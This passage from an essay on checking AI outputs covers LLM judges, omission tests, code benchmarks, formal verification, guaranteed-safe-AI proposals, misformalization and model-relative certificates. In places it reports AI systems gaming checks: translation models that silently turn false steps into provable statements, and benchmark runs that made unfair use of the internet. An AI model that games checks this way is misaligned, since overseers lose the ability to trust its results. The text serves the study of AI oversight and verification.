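A language model can also judge an output as a whole. It receives the request and the output, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a score, or it compares two outputs and picks the better one. Before relying on its verdicts, a careful user compares some of them with expert verdicts on the same outputs. Qian and Ge count this calibration as part of the work a check requires, because "poorly calibrated judges reward persuasive falsehoods".

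Judges do better when they can look things up. Huang and colleagues built one that reads the whole report, searches for documents and asks follow-up questions about each before giving a verdict. On their set of claims from research reports, whose labels auditors had repeatedly corrected, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an older method that checks claims one at a time, and 14.3 points more accurate than a general research agent. These results may somewhat overstate its advantage, because AI agents of this kind had proposed some of the label corrections.

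A judge that is given only the warehouse briefing would probably approve it, since the briefing is clear, accurate and well sourced. A judge with a search tool might find the notice about the bridge, but only if it searched for road closures. The director cannot tell from an approval whether the judge ran that search.

### Looking for what is missing

Researchers have also built checks for omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes one fact in a source document and measures how much the summary depends on it. If the source included the city's notice, the tester could change "the bridge will close" to "the bridge will stay open". A summary that stays the same under such changes probably leaves the bridge out. The method distinguished omitted facts from included ones in tests on four language models, although its scores also varied with the wording of the source.

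*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gives a language model all the facts from a news article and a subset of them, and asks whether the subset would seriously mislead a reader. Texts that kept fewer facts were more likely to mislead. Leaving out a caveat or a piece of counterevidence could also make a text misleading, even when it kept many of the other facts. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) similarly compares news previews with the full articles, and treats the articles as the authority on what the previews left out.

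All three methods need a source that contains the missing fact. They suit summaries because the reader can supply the full document. The warehouse briefing has no such document, since its sources are whatever the producer chose to open. If the producer never visited the city's website, the sources contain no notice to change. *COVERAGE-TRACE* also requires someone to name the fact to test, and a director who could name the bridge closure would have little need for the test.

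### Code that works but is not fit to merge

Software is a borderline case because automated tests can check much of what people want from a program. But a project's maintainers may still reject a change that passes every test.

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark tries to measure this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an AI system has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. A user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. One of the task's mandatory criteria rejects this solution.

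More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The grading combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else.
- Any tests that the AI system wrote must fail on the original, faulty code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- Limits on files and lines reject changes that touch unrelated parts of the project.
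- A language model adapts the tests to superficial differences, such as a different function name.
- Another language model check grades readability and style.

A solution that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the items it satisfies. The task writers checked whether deliberately bad code could pass their rubrics and whether unusual but valid solutions would be wrongly rejected. Lu and colleagues report that wrong solutions pass 81 percent less often than on SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark. Looking up the answer can also earn poor work a high score, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that version 1.1 gave zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet.

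Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43 percent more mandatory criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, a thorough solution fixes both. Checking for such omissions is feasible because the whole codebase is available and a maintainer has already worked out what a solution might miss.

When Cognition published version 2.0 in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent and Grok 4.7 with 28.6 percent. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 percent in November. These figures are average scores, not the share of mergeable solutions. Since no solution can score above 100 percent, at least 49.1 percent of Fable's attempts must have met every mandatory criterion.

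Even maintainers can approve faulty solutions. Cognition checked solutions that projects had merged and often found subtle cases that the code handled wrongly. An AI agent discovered a security vulnerability in one of them. The benchmark's reference solution differs from the merged one in 80 percent of tasks.

Few users can spend 40 hours preparing to check one piece of work. An alternative is to have an AI system write the checker. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models could write checkers for 222 tasks, which ranged from simulated customer service to software repairs. Each model saw what someone solving the task would see. The researchers then ran its checker on valid and invalid solutions the model had not seen. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79 to 96 percent of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of the valid ones.

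In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the task allowed. Astra's checkers had the best overall result, but they accepted only 67 percent of valid solutions and let through 7 percent of deliberate attacks, so they were neither complete nor sound. Yin and colleagues also dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of defects in the source benchmarks, and in 35 of these the existing checker counted skipped tests as passed.

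### When ranking is enough

Supporters of rubrics and judges can reply that many uses do not require a sound verdict on each output. A company choosing between two AI systems only needs to know which one usually writes better briefings. If a judge picks the better briefing 70 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the better system will almost certainly be ahead after 100 comparisons. This is a good argument for using judges to compare systems, and to choose between drafts when one will be used anyway.

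Ranking systems by many comparisons depends on the judge's errors being unrelated to the difference between the systems. If the judge likes long answers and the worse system writes longer ones, more comparisons will only make the wrong result look more certain. Small differences between systems also depend on the choice of criteria. In Cognition's comparison of eight models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, but SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth under the newer version. Training a system on a judge's rankings also adds the pressure described earlier.

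Even a perfect ranking may not be enough for the food bank's director. If the AI system writes ten briefings and none mentions the bridge, the director can pick the best of the ten and the food bank may still sign a five-year lease on a warehouse that its trucks cannot reach for two years.

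## Recasting tasks into checkable forms

Instead of a briefing, the food bank's director could also ask an AI system for something easier to check, such as a schedule of truck deliveries for the first month at the new warehouse. If the director has the opening hours of every delivery address, each truck's weight limit and a map of planned road closures, a short program can check that every address gets its delivery while it is open, that no truck is overloaded and that no route uses a closed road. If the bridge closure makes such a schedule impossible, nothing the AI system submits will pass, and the director will have a reason to ask why before signing the lease.

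Recasting means replacing a task with one whose outputs a checker can certify, in the hope of keeping most of the original task's value. The schedule keeps part of the briefing's value. It would expose the problem with the bridge if someone has marked the closure on the map, but it doesn't show whether the rent is fair or whether the food bank needs the space.

A recasting is full if the certified output is all that the user needs. Someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true can accept a formal proof and ignore everything else the AI system wrote. In a partial recasting, the checker certifies only some of what the user needs. It may certify one property of a tool that the AI system writes, such as that a route planner never uses a road marked as closed, or one part of an answer, such as the schedule in a longer briefing. The rest needs as much scrutiny as before, but readers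 may give it less because it comes with something that passed a check.

### The argument for recasting

The most ambitious proposal is in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which would extend Necula's scheme from code to machines, so that drones, laboratory equipment and AI chips would not act without a proof of safety. Even a superintelligent system could not prove something false, though it could manipulate other kinds of evidence, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that proof is the only guaranteed way to control such a system.

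*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a broader family of methods with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides evidence, at best a proof, that the AI system or its output meets the specification according to the world model. For the delivery schedule, the map is the world model, the rules about hours, weights and closures are the specification, and the checking program is the verifier.

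Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength, from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. They consider at least level 8 necessary for a strong guarantee.

Whether this approach works for a particular task depends on five premises:

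1. People can specify the harms that matter.
2. People can model the relevant part of the world.
3. AI systems can find the proofs.
4. People can audit a specification more easily than the output.
5. The recast task keeps most of the value of the original.

### Specifying harm

Some valuable specifications are short. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. A whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define exactly what it means for a self-driving car's software to recognize objects correctly, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for the car as a whole.

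Harm to the outside world is much harder to define than a break-in. A login rule concerns one machine, and the machine's programmers can know all its parts. A rule that a program must never harm any other computer would have to cover servers its programmers have never seen, and one of these might have an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary requests could trigger. Advice from a chatbot raises the same problem with people, since its effects depend on who follows it and in what circumstances.

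Engineers can respond by making the specification stricter than necessary, for example by allowing a program to contact only three servers whose behavior they know. The program then cannot send a harmful request to any other server, but it cannot send a useful one either. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal target of some kind, so the difficulty is not unique to proofs. But a company can train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers without ever defining harm. Ratings are an imperfect target, but they don't have to support a proof. The premise is more plausible for rules about what a machine may do than for rules about everything that may follow from it.

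### Modelling the relevant part of the world

A model doesn't have to predict everything. Suppose a robot shares a warehouse floor with workers. Nobody can predict a worker's next step, but engineers can assume that workers may move in any direction at up to 3 meters per second. If the robot takes half a second to notice a worker and stop, and moves at most half a meter in that time, the two can get at most 2 meters closer before it stops. A robot that brakes whenever a worker comes within 2.5 meters will therefore stop before they touch. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call nondeterminism, for people and other complex systems.

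Engineers can also design a system with the proof in mind. They only need a method that works for their own robot, not for every possible robot, and they can put up a fence if people's movements are too hard to bound.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that a world model only replaces doubt about whether the AI system is safe with doubt about whether the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, would rather list the threats and ask directly how serious each one is. Assuming that people may do anything also works better for robots than for chatbots. If the model allows readers to do anything with an answer, some of them will use it to do harm, so hardly any useful answer can pass.

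Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough. They also argue that an AI system is a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models must be possible. But a system may predict the world well even if nobody can turn its knowledge into a model that people can inspect. A safety proof also has to cover every plan an attacker could use, even though the attacker has to be right about only one.

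### Certifying that a DNA sequence is harmless

Both sides of this debate use DNA synthesis machines as an example. These machines build molecules from a text in four letters. Biologists use the molecules in research and medicine, but someone could also try to make a virus. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to work only with a proof of safety. In the version by Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification rejects any sequence that could help produce a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance, and accepts sequences with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. An AI system must then verify that the risk from a given sequence is below a conservative limit.

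For a new sequence of 1,000 letters, the proof would have to establish which molecules a cell would make from it, what those molecules would do in a human body, and how their effects would vary between people and over the years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life cycle of a bacterial cell that has unusually few genes and is far simpler than a human cell.

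Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone, so biologists would have to measure those facts however fast computers became. Hatfield-Dodds compares the proposal to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The number is rhetorical, but nobody has a model that could support such a proof. Even a perfect model of the body could not predict misuse, because the same sequence may help one customer develop a vaccine and another make a weapon.

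Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much narrower and more realistic goal, a synthesizer that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". The machine could reject any order that shares a run of 50 letters with the genome of a listed pathogen. An order of 1,000 letters contains 951 runs of that length, and a program can look them all up in a moment. Because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein, the program would also have to compare proteins. Engineers could then try to prove that the machine's software never starts work on an order that fails the check.

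Passing this check shows only that an order does not match the list of dangerous sequences. An unlisted dangerous sequence would also pass, and the fear that AI systems will design new pathogens is one of the main reasons for demanding proofs. Allowing only sequences on a permitted list would prevent this, if the list is correct, but the machine would then reject every new sequence, including those for new medicines. Checking orders against a list of known dangers answers the objection that DNA screening is impossible to verify, but its supporters cannot also claim the benefits of proving that an order is safe.

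### Finding the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro describe finding a proof as a search through possible texts. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the proof, while a program that checks proofs can be as short as 300 lines. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much easier. In their simplified formula, finding a proof of length 2*n* requires searching 2²ⁿ candidates, but finding its two halves separately requires searching only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. If *n* is 20, splitting the proof reduces the search from about 1.1 trillion candidates to about 2.1 million.

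In 2023 they conceded that AI systems could not yet verify programs without human help, but they expected rapid progress, and in mathematics they were right. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, reports that AI systems now routinely solve over 99 percent of miniF2F, an older high-school-level test. One system also solved nine open problems from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

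Proofs about neural networks are much harder. Hatfield-Dodds notes that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round these numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the real network. Checking what a network produces instead of the network itself can avoid these problems. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to write conventional programs that come with proofs, and those programs to do the critical work.

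Even in mathematics, many AI results come without a formal proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) discusses OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean had verified 162 of the manuscripts, or 22 percent. OpenAI later withdrew and revised several manuscripts because of errors. Most of the unverified manuscripts may well be right, but readers have no certificate for them unless someone formalizes them.

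### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A certificate saves work only if the specification is easier to judge than the output, as it often is in mathematics. For the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI used a statement from the *Formal Conjectures* collection and changed only technical details such as notation. Mathematicians also used formal proofs of statements already in the collection to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem. A producer that writes its own statement has more room to choose a convenient one.

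A misformalization is a formal statement that does not match the intended one. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. A problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each child gets 4. An AI system translated this into Lean as a question about which number divides 12, leaving out the 4 candies per child. Lean therefore accepts a proof that the answer is 6, as well as a proof of the correct answer, 3.

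If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts two, the formal statement must be wrong. Lin and colleagues used this as a test on 626 mathematics problems, most of them from competitions. It flagged 1.8 percent of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the formal statements, and at least 6.1 percent of the statements from three open-weight translation systems. The true error rates are probably higher, because the test misses any error that does not cause Lean to accept a second answer.

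Translation is less reliable when the original is false. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The error rate was about 11 times as high for incorrect steps, which a checker needs to reject. Sometimes the system corrected a student's mistake because Lean could not process the statement otherwise.

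*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems for such silent corrections. The researchers altered 12,784 correct reasoning steps to make each one false. Many systems still translated false steps into statements that Lean could prove. One system restricted *x* to whole numbers, which made the assumption 3ˣ = 5 impossible. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The four systems trained for translation made more silent corrections than the four general-purpose models. The specialized system that was best at translating correct steps was also the most prone to correcting false ones. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training systems to produce provable statements.

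A small change can also make a theorem trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions always reach a maximum. Applied to a hiking trail, a similar statement would be that some point on the trail is at least as high as all the others. If a translator reverses the order, the statement says only that for every point on the trail, some point is at least as high. This is true of any trail, because every point is as high as itself. According to *The Faithfulness Gap*, current translation systems accept both kinds of statement.

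Errors like these also affect measurements of AI ability. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some formal problems in miniF2F were easier than the originals because they had simpler goals or extra assumptions.

Human reviewers can catch many misformalizations, but they have to know both Lean and the relevant area of mathematics. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 misformalizations. Some were translation errors, and others came from a missing condition or a mistake in the original text. More than a third of the collection consists of supporting statements that test or develop its definitions. AI systems also regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations.

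Formalization can expose errors as well as introduce them. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) was formalized in Lean by GPT-5.6 Sol at the author's request. Within a day, this revealed gaps in the paper's arguments that several AI reviews had missed. But a later comparison with the manuscript showed that the first formal version relied on assumptions that did not follow from those in the paper.

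DeMillo and Lipton think the problem goes beyond translation. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces states that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside has twice as many of each and gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to define exactly which solids the formula covers. People may therefore discover the right specification only by arguing about attempted proofs. This is a serious warning about new concepts, but DeMillo and Lipton go too far in predicting that definitions will never be settled for truly interesting theorems. The statements mathematicians used for the Jacobian and Hopf results existed before the proofs.

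### Turning intentions into specifications

Outside mathematics, there is often no earlier statement to compare with. Lahiri (2026) discusses this problem for software in *Intent Formalization*. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might mean keeping one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping both, which gives 1, 3, 4. As with the manager's list of customers, only the user knows which result is right.

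Even experts overlook gaps in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and prohibited repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions. An automated test exposed the gap by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and checking whether the specification still accepted them. The corrected version also requires every shared element to appear in the result.

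Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for translating what users want into checkable specifications. A system called TiCoder is designed to make the user's part easy by generating several candidate programs, looking for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asking the user about those inputs. For example, it might ask whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. Answering no makes clear that the result should not contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the rate at which they correctly judged AI-written code from 40 to 84 percent. The study used small benchmark problems, so it does not show how well the method works for large programs.

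Answering such questions is easier than reading code, which supports the idea that people can audit specifications. But users can only answer questions about cases that someone raises. The food bank's director could approve a hundred sample routes without learning about a closure missing from the map.

### How much value remains

DeMillo and Lipton also argue that even with a perfect specification and a perfect checker, a proof nobody could read would convey only a single bit of information, verified or not verified. They say mathematicians value proofs mainly for ideas they can use elsewhere.

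How much this matters depends on what the user wants. A bank that asks whether anyone can get past its login software may need only a yes or no. Mathematicians can also recover ideas from a formal proof afterward. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a readable account of a proof that an AI system first produced in Lean. The paper also describes an earlier AI proof that had settled one version of the problem. It was unclear whether that was the intended version, and a better write-up of the proof would not have resolved this.

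Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI systems writing verified tools, but doubts that such tools can replace other AI systems. Conventional programs are unlikely to match machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using it for those tasks and will still have to deal with the risks. Someone could also turn a tool into an agent with very little work, by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and connecting its answers to a robot.

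Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their most ambitious proposals may fail, and argue that partial successes would still be useful. This argument is a strong defense of partial recasting. A verified login system protects a hospital's records even if nobody can verify the AI system that recommends treatments there. But the defense is a much weaker claim than the original argument, because most of the value and much of the danger lie in the treatments.

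### The UK's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding these ideas through its Safeguarded AI program, which began in mid-2024. In its original thesis, from early that year, ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped success would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a framework that checks for such guarantees.

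In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out version 2.0 of the thesis, from May 2026. ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning part of the program and moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning AI models to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann, the program's director, explains that AI progressed faster than expected. Presumably, general-purpose models had become good enough at formal work that training special ones was no longer worth the cost. Ammann also considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient.

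ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first application because AI systems are getting better at attacks and earlier work shows that verification can help. In a project run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, attackers tested real systems that contained formally verified software, including a crewed helicopter. Verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. But the effort needed to prove such software correct used to grow steeply with its size, and ARIA hopes that AI can change this. Software is also better suited to recasting than most subjects, because a formal model can match a program much more closely than it can match an epidemic.

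Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness for models of epidemics, the climate or the economy. The evidence in these fields comes from many sources, and researchers are often unsure what causes what. A checker could still confirm, for example, that everyone who leaves the infected group in an epidemic model joins either the recovered or the dead. This check would reveal an error if people vanished from the model, but it wouldn't show whether the model is right about how fast the disease spreads.

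Ammann expects that as AI systems take over more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. ARIA therefore also supports work on how to show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and on how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. Both problems remain open. The program runs until the end of 2027.

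### Tasks recast so far

Outside mathematics, recasting has gone furthest in software with clear boundaries. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI systems translate written descriptions of network data formats into formal specifications, and another tool generates code that provably meets them. 3DGen has produced parsers (programs that read incoming data) for 20 standard formats, including one that computers use to look up internet addresses. These parsers are an example of full recasting because the certified code is what the user wanted. The method needs a format whose rules people can agree on, and Galois could not find such rules for PDF.

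More often, only part of a task is recast into a checkable form. In one test on real bugs from large Java projects, AI-written conditions on what programs should return caught about one in eight. Engineers also routinely write safety specifications for robot and drone controllers, such as limits on the probability of a collision. These specifications cover how a machine moves but not whether its task is a good idea.

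Some other tasks, such as giving medical advice, are far from checkable. Dalrymple and colleagues include an AI system for diagnosis among their examples of what guaranteed safe AI might achieve. Their outline specification requires the system to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments. That aim is uncontroversial, but a checker could not apply it without already knowing what was wrong with the patient and which treatment would work.

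## Certificates that hold relative to a model of the world

If the food bank's map doesn't show that a road is closed, a delivery schedule can pass every check even though the trucks will have to turn back. The schedule has a model-relative certificate, which proves a property of a mathematical model of the world, not of the world. Every proof about a physical system has this limit because it has to start from a description of the system that someone chose.

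### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose the level in a water tank has to stay between 0, where the pump runs dry, and 10, where the tank overflows. An AI system designs a controller that aims for a level of 5. At each step the controller removes a fifth of the deviation from 5, and changes in the inflow then move the level up or down by at most 0.5. If *d* is the deviation now and *w* is the disturbance, the deviation after the next step is

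*d*′ = 0.8*d* + *w*, where *w* is between −0.5 and 0.5

The AI system claims that the level will always stay safe, and as a certificate it supplies a single number, 2.5. The checker works out the worst that can happen when the level is 2.5 away from the target:

0.8 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5

Even the largest disturbance cannot push the level further out, and the result is smaller from any point closer to the target. A level that starts between 2.5 and 7.5 therefore always stays in that range. Simulations could not prove this, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of disturbances, but the check takes one multiplication and one addition.

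Control engineers use the same method for aircraft and robots. They look for a barrier function, which assigns each state of a system a number that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. For the tank, 2.5 minus the size of the deviation works. According to *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026), a system that has a barrier function never leaves the safe region. The difficult part is proving that the number cannot drop below zero as the system moves. For continuous motion, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that, under mild conditions, it is enough to show that the number is not falling at the edge. If the model allows disturbances, this must hold for every one of them.

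Barrier functions for complicated systems can be very hard to find. Ammann suggests training neural networks to serve as barrier functions, for example to certify a controller that keeps a power grid stable.

Suppose a storm adds 1.2 to the tank at every step. The deviation approaches 1.2 / 0.2 = 6, which would put the level at 11. A tank that starts at 5 reaches 9.99 after eight steps and overflows on the ninth. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to disturbances of up to 0.5.

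*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. Renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" would not make any car safer, because the proof would still be about the same model. The model is not quite accurate for real balls either, because it assumes that they lose no speed when they bounce.

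### How much doubt about the model matters

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied reports that put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion or less. They argue that such a figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The same reasoning gives a limit on what a model-relative certificate is worth:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given an adequate model) + P(model inadequate)

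A model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features precisely enough, so a model of the tank can usually ignore evaporation.

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is adequate, and engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that the model is inadequate. The overall probability of harm is then at most 1.0001 percent. A stronger proof with a limit of one in a billion would barely change this bound, but halving the chance that the model is inadequate would nearly halve it.

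One objection is that harm does not always follow when a model is inadequate. Real balls lose speed when they bounce, which contradicts Platzer's model, but this only makes them rise less high, so the conclusion still holds. The exact formula allows for such cases:

P(harm) = P(harm given adequate) × P(adequate) + P(harm given inadequate) × P(inadequate)

If an inadequate model leads to harm only once in 100 times, the engineers' estimate of the risk falls from about 1 percent to about 0.01 percent, which is still 100 times the proved figure. This estimate depends on judgment, because the proof covers only the cases in which the model is adequate. Once in 100 times may be too optimistic, since a hostile producer could look for actions whose harm the model leaves out.

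Errors in the model could also make the calculated risk too high. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but a calculated risk of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, while it can be too low by much more.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof removes most calculation errors but does little about errors of theory or model. In 1954 the United States tested a nuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a member of a Japanese fishing crew. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which greatly increased the yield. Checking their calculation in Lean would not have revealed that omission.

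A 1 percent doubt is not extreme for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions are a rough guide because some are due to misconduct and many flawed papers are not retracted.

### Guarantees that depend on similar data

Some guarantees don't require a model of how the world works. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. It assumes only that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

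Suppose the food bank has recorded how many minutes each of 99 deliveries was off from its predicted time. If the next delivery is exchangeable with these, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking from smallest to largest. So the food bank can conclude, without knowing anything about traffic, that there is at least a 90 percent chance that the next error will be no larger than the 90th smallest so far.

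Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this method as a filter for false claims in AI-written answers. A program scores how likely each claim in an answer is to be true. For each answer in a calibration set, whose claims are already labeled, it finds the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim. It then picks a cutoff high enough for at least 90 percent of these answers and applies it to new ones. If the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, a filtered answer has at least a 90 percent chance of containing no false claims.

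As with a confidence score, users cannot tell which answers still contain errors. The filter can only delete claims, not add missing ones. An empty answer counts as free of false claims, and when Chen and colleagues set a strict target, the filter often removed so much that the answers were of little use.

The guarantee also failed when the data changed. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on answers from a different model, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data raised the share back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

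The assumption can fail even when the same model answers the same kind of question. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions. For each question, the method produced a set of options that should include the right answer 90 percent of the time. When calibration and use had the same settings, the sets included it 90.2 percent of the time. They then calibrated with different settings for temperature, which affects how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and for how coarsely the computer rounds the model's internal numbers. The average fell to 63.9 percent, and the worst result was 50.8 percent. A company might change the rounding to save memory without realizing that users' guarantees depend on it.

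### Power grids and public policy

Carrying out a plan can itself cause a change of this kind, because people may behave differently in response. How much this matters depends on the plan.

Ammann lists energy scheduling as a possible use for planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees relative to a formal model. Suppose a region has four power plants that can each supply 300 megawatts, and its grid operator expects demand tomorrow to stay below 850 megawatts. A program can confirm that if any one plant fails, the other three can still supply 900. A fuller check would also calculate the flow through every power line, using physical laws that stay the same whatever the schedule. The demand forecast is a weaker part of the model than the physics, but operators can check it against years of records.

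A public-health plan depends much more on how people respond. Suppose that during an epidemic each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, while restaurants are closed and many people stay at home out of caution. An AI system proposes reopening the restaurants and proves that in its model this raises the figure to 0.95. Because that is still below 1, the epidemic should keep shrinking, from 1,000 new cases to about 600 after ten rounds of infection. But if people take the reopening as a sign that the danger has passed and also start visiting each other at home, the figure might rise to 1.05, and after ten rounds there would be about 1,630 new cases.

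Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in 1976. People adapt to a policy, so a pattern in data from an old policy may not hold under a new one. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) applies the critique to AI models that learn how an economy works. A model that only fits past data combines people's preferences and the policy of the time into one pattern, so its predictions for a different policy are biased. A structural model represents preferences and technology separately from policy and recalculates how people would act under the new policy. This solves the problem only if the new policy leaves preferences and technology unchanged, which a checker would have to assume.

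*Economic World Model* (2026) uses neural networks to learn from past data how households behave, then keeps this behavior fixed while adjusting the rest of the model. A certificate based on such a model would hold only if households responded to a new policy as their past behavior suggests.

Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites a 2005 study that found it only modestly important for models of monetary policy. It also cites a 2001 study showing that a standard test cannot detect the problem in small samples, so a negative result from that test is weak evidence that the problem is absent. Its clearest example is the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation. On one account, the measured curve became flatter because central banks had changed how they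 set policy, so anyone who relied on the old curve would have relied on a pattern that policy was weakening.

Even a power grid depends partly on how people behave. If the operator offers cheap electricity at midnight and 50,000 drivers respond by charging their cars at 7 kilowatts each, they add 350 megawatts of load at an hour when the forecast assumed low demand. Engineers could still put a firm limit on this effect by counting the chargers, but nobody can list all the ways a population might respond to a new tax.

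### Conservative models and several models

An obvious remedy is to assume larger disturbances than anyone expects. The tank's controller can handle disturbances of up to 1, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. This is twice the original limit, although the level might be anywhere between 0 and 10. No proof exists for disturbances of 1.2, because the tank can overflow. This failure shows the engineers that they need a stronger controller. One that removed half of the deviation at each step would keep the level within 2.4 of the target, because 0.5 × 2.4 + 1.2 = 2.4.

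Conservative assumptions about people can be much more restrictive. If the health ministry assumed that any reopening might add 0.1 to the infection figure through visits at home, it could not certify even the smallest reopening while the figure stood at 0.9. Keeping everything closed also does harm, which the certificate would not cover unless the specification included it.

Ord and colleagues warn that conservative estimates do not protect against errors in the theory, the model or the calculations. The designers of Castle Bravo could have widened the range for every number in their model and still have left out lithium-7.

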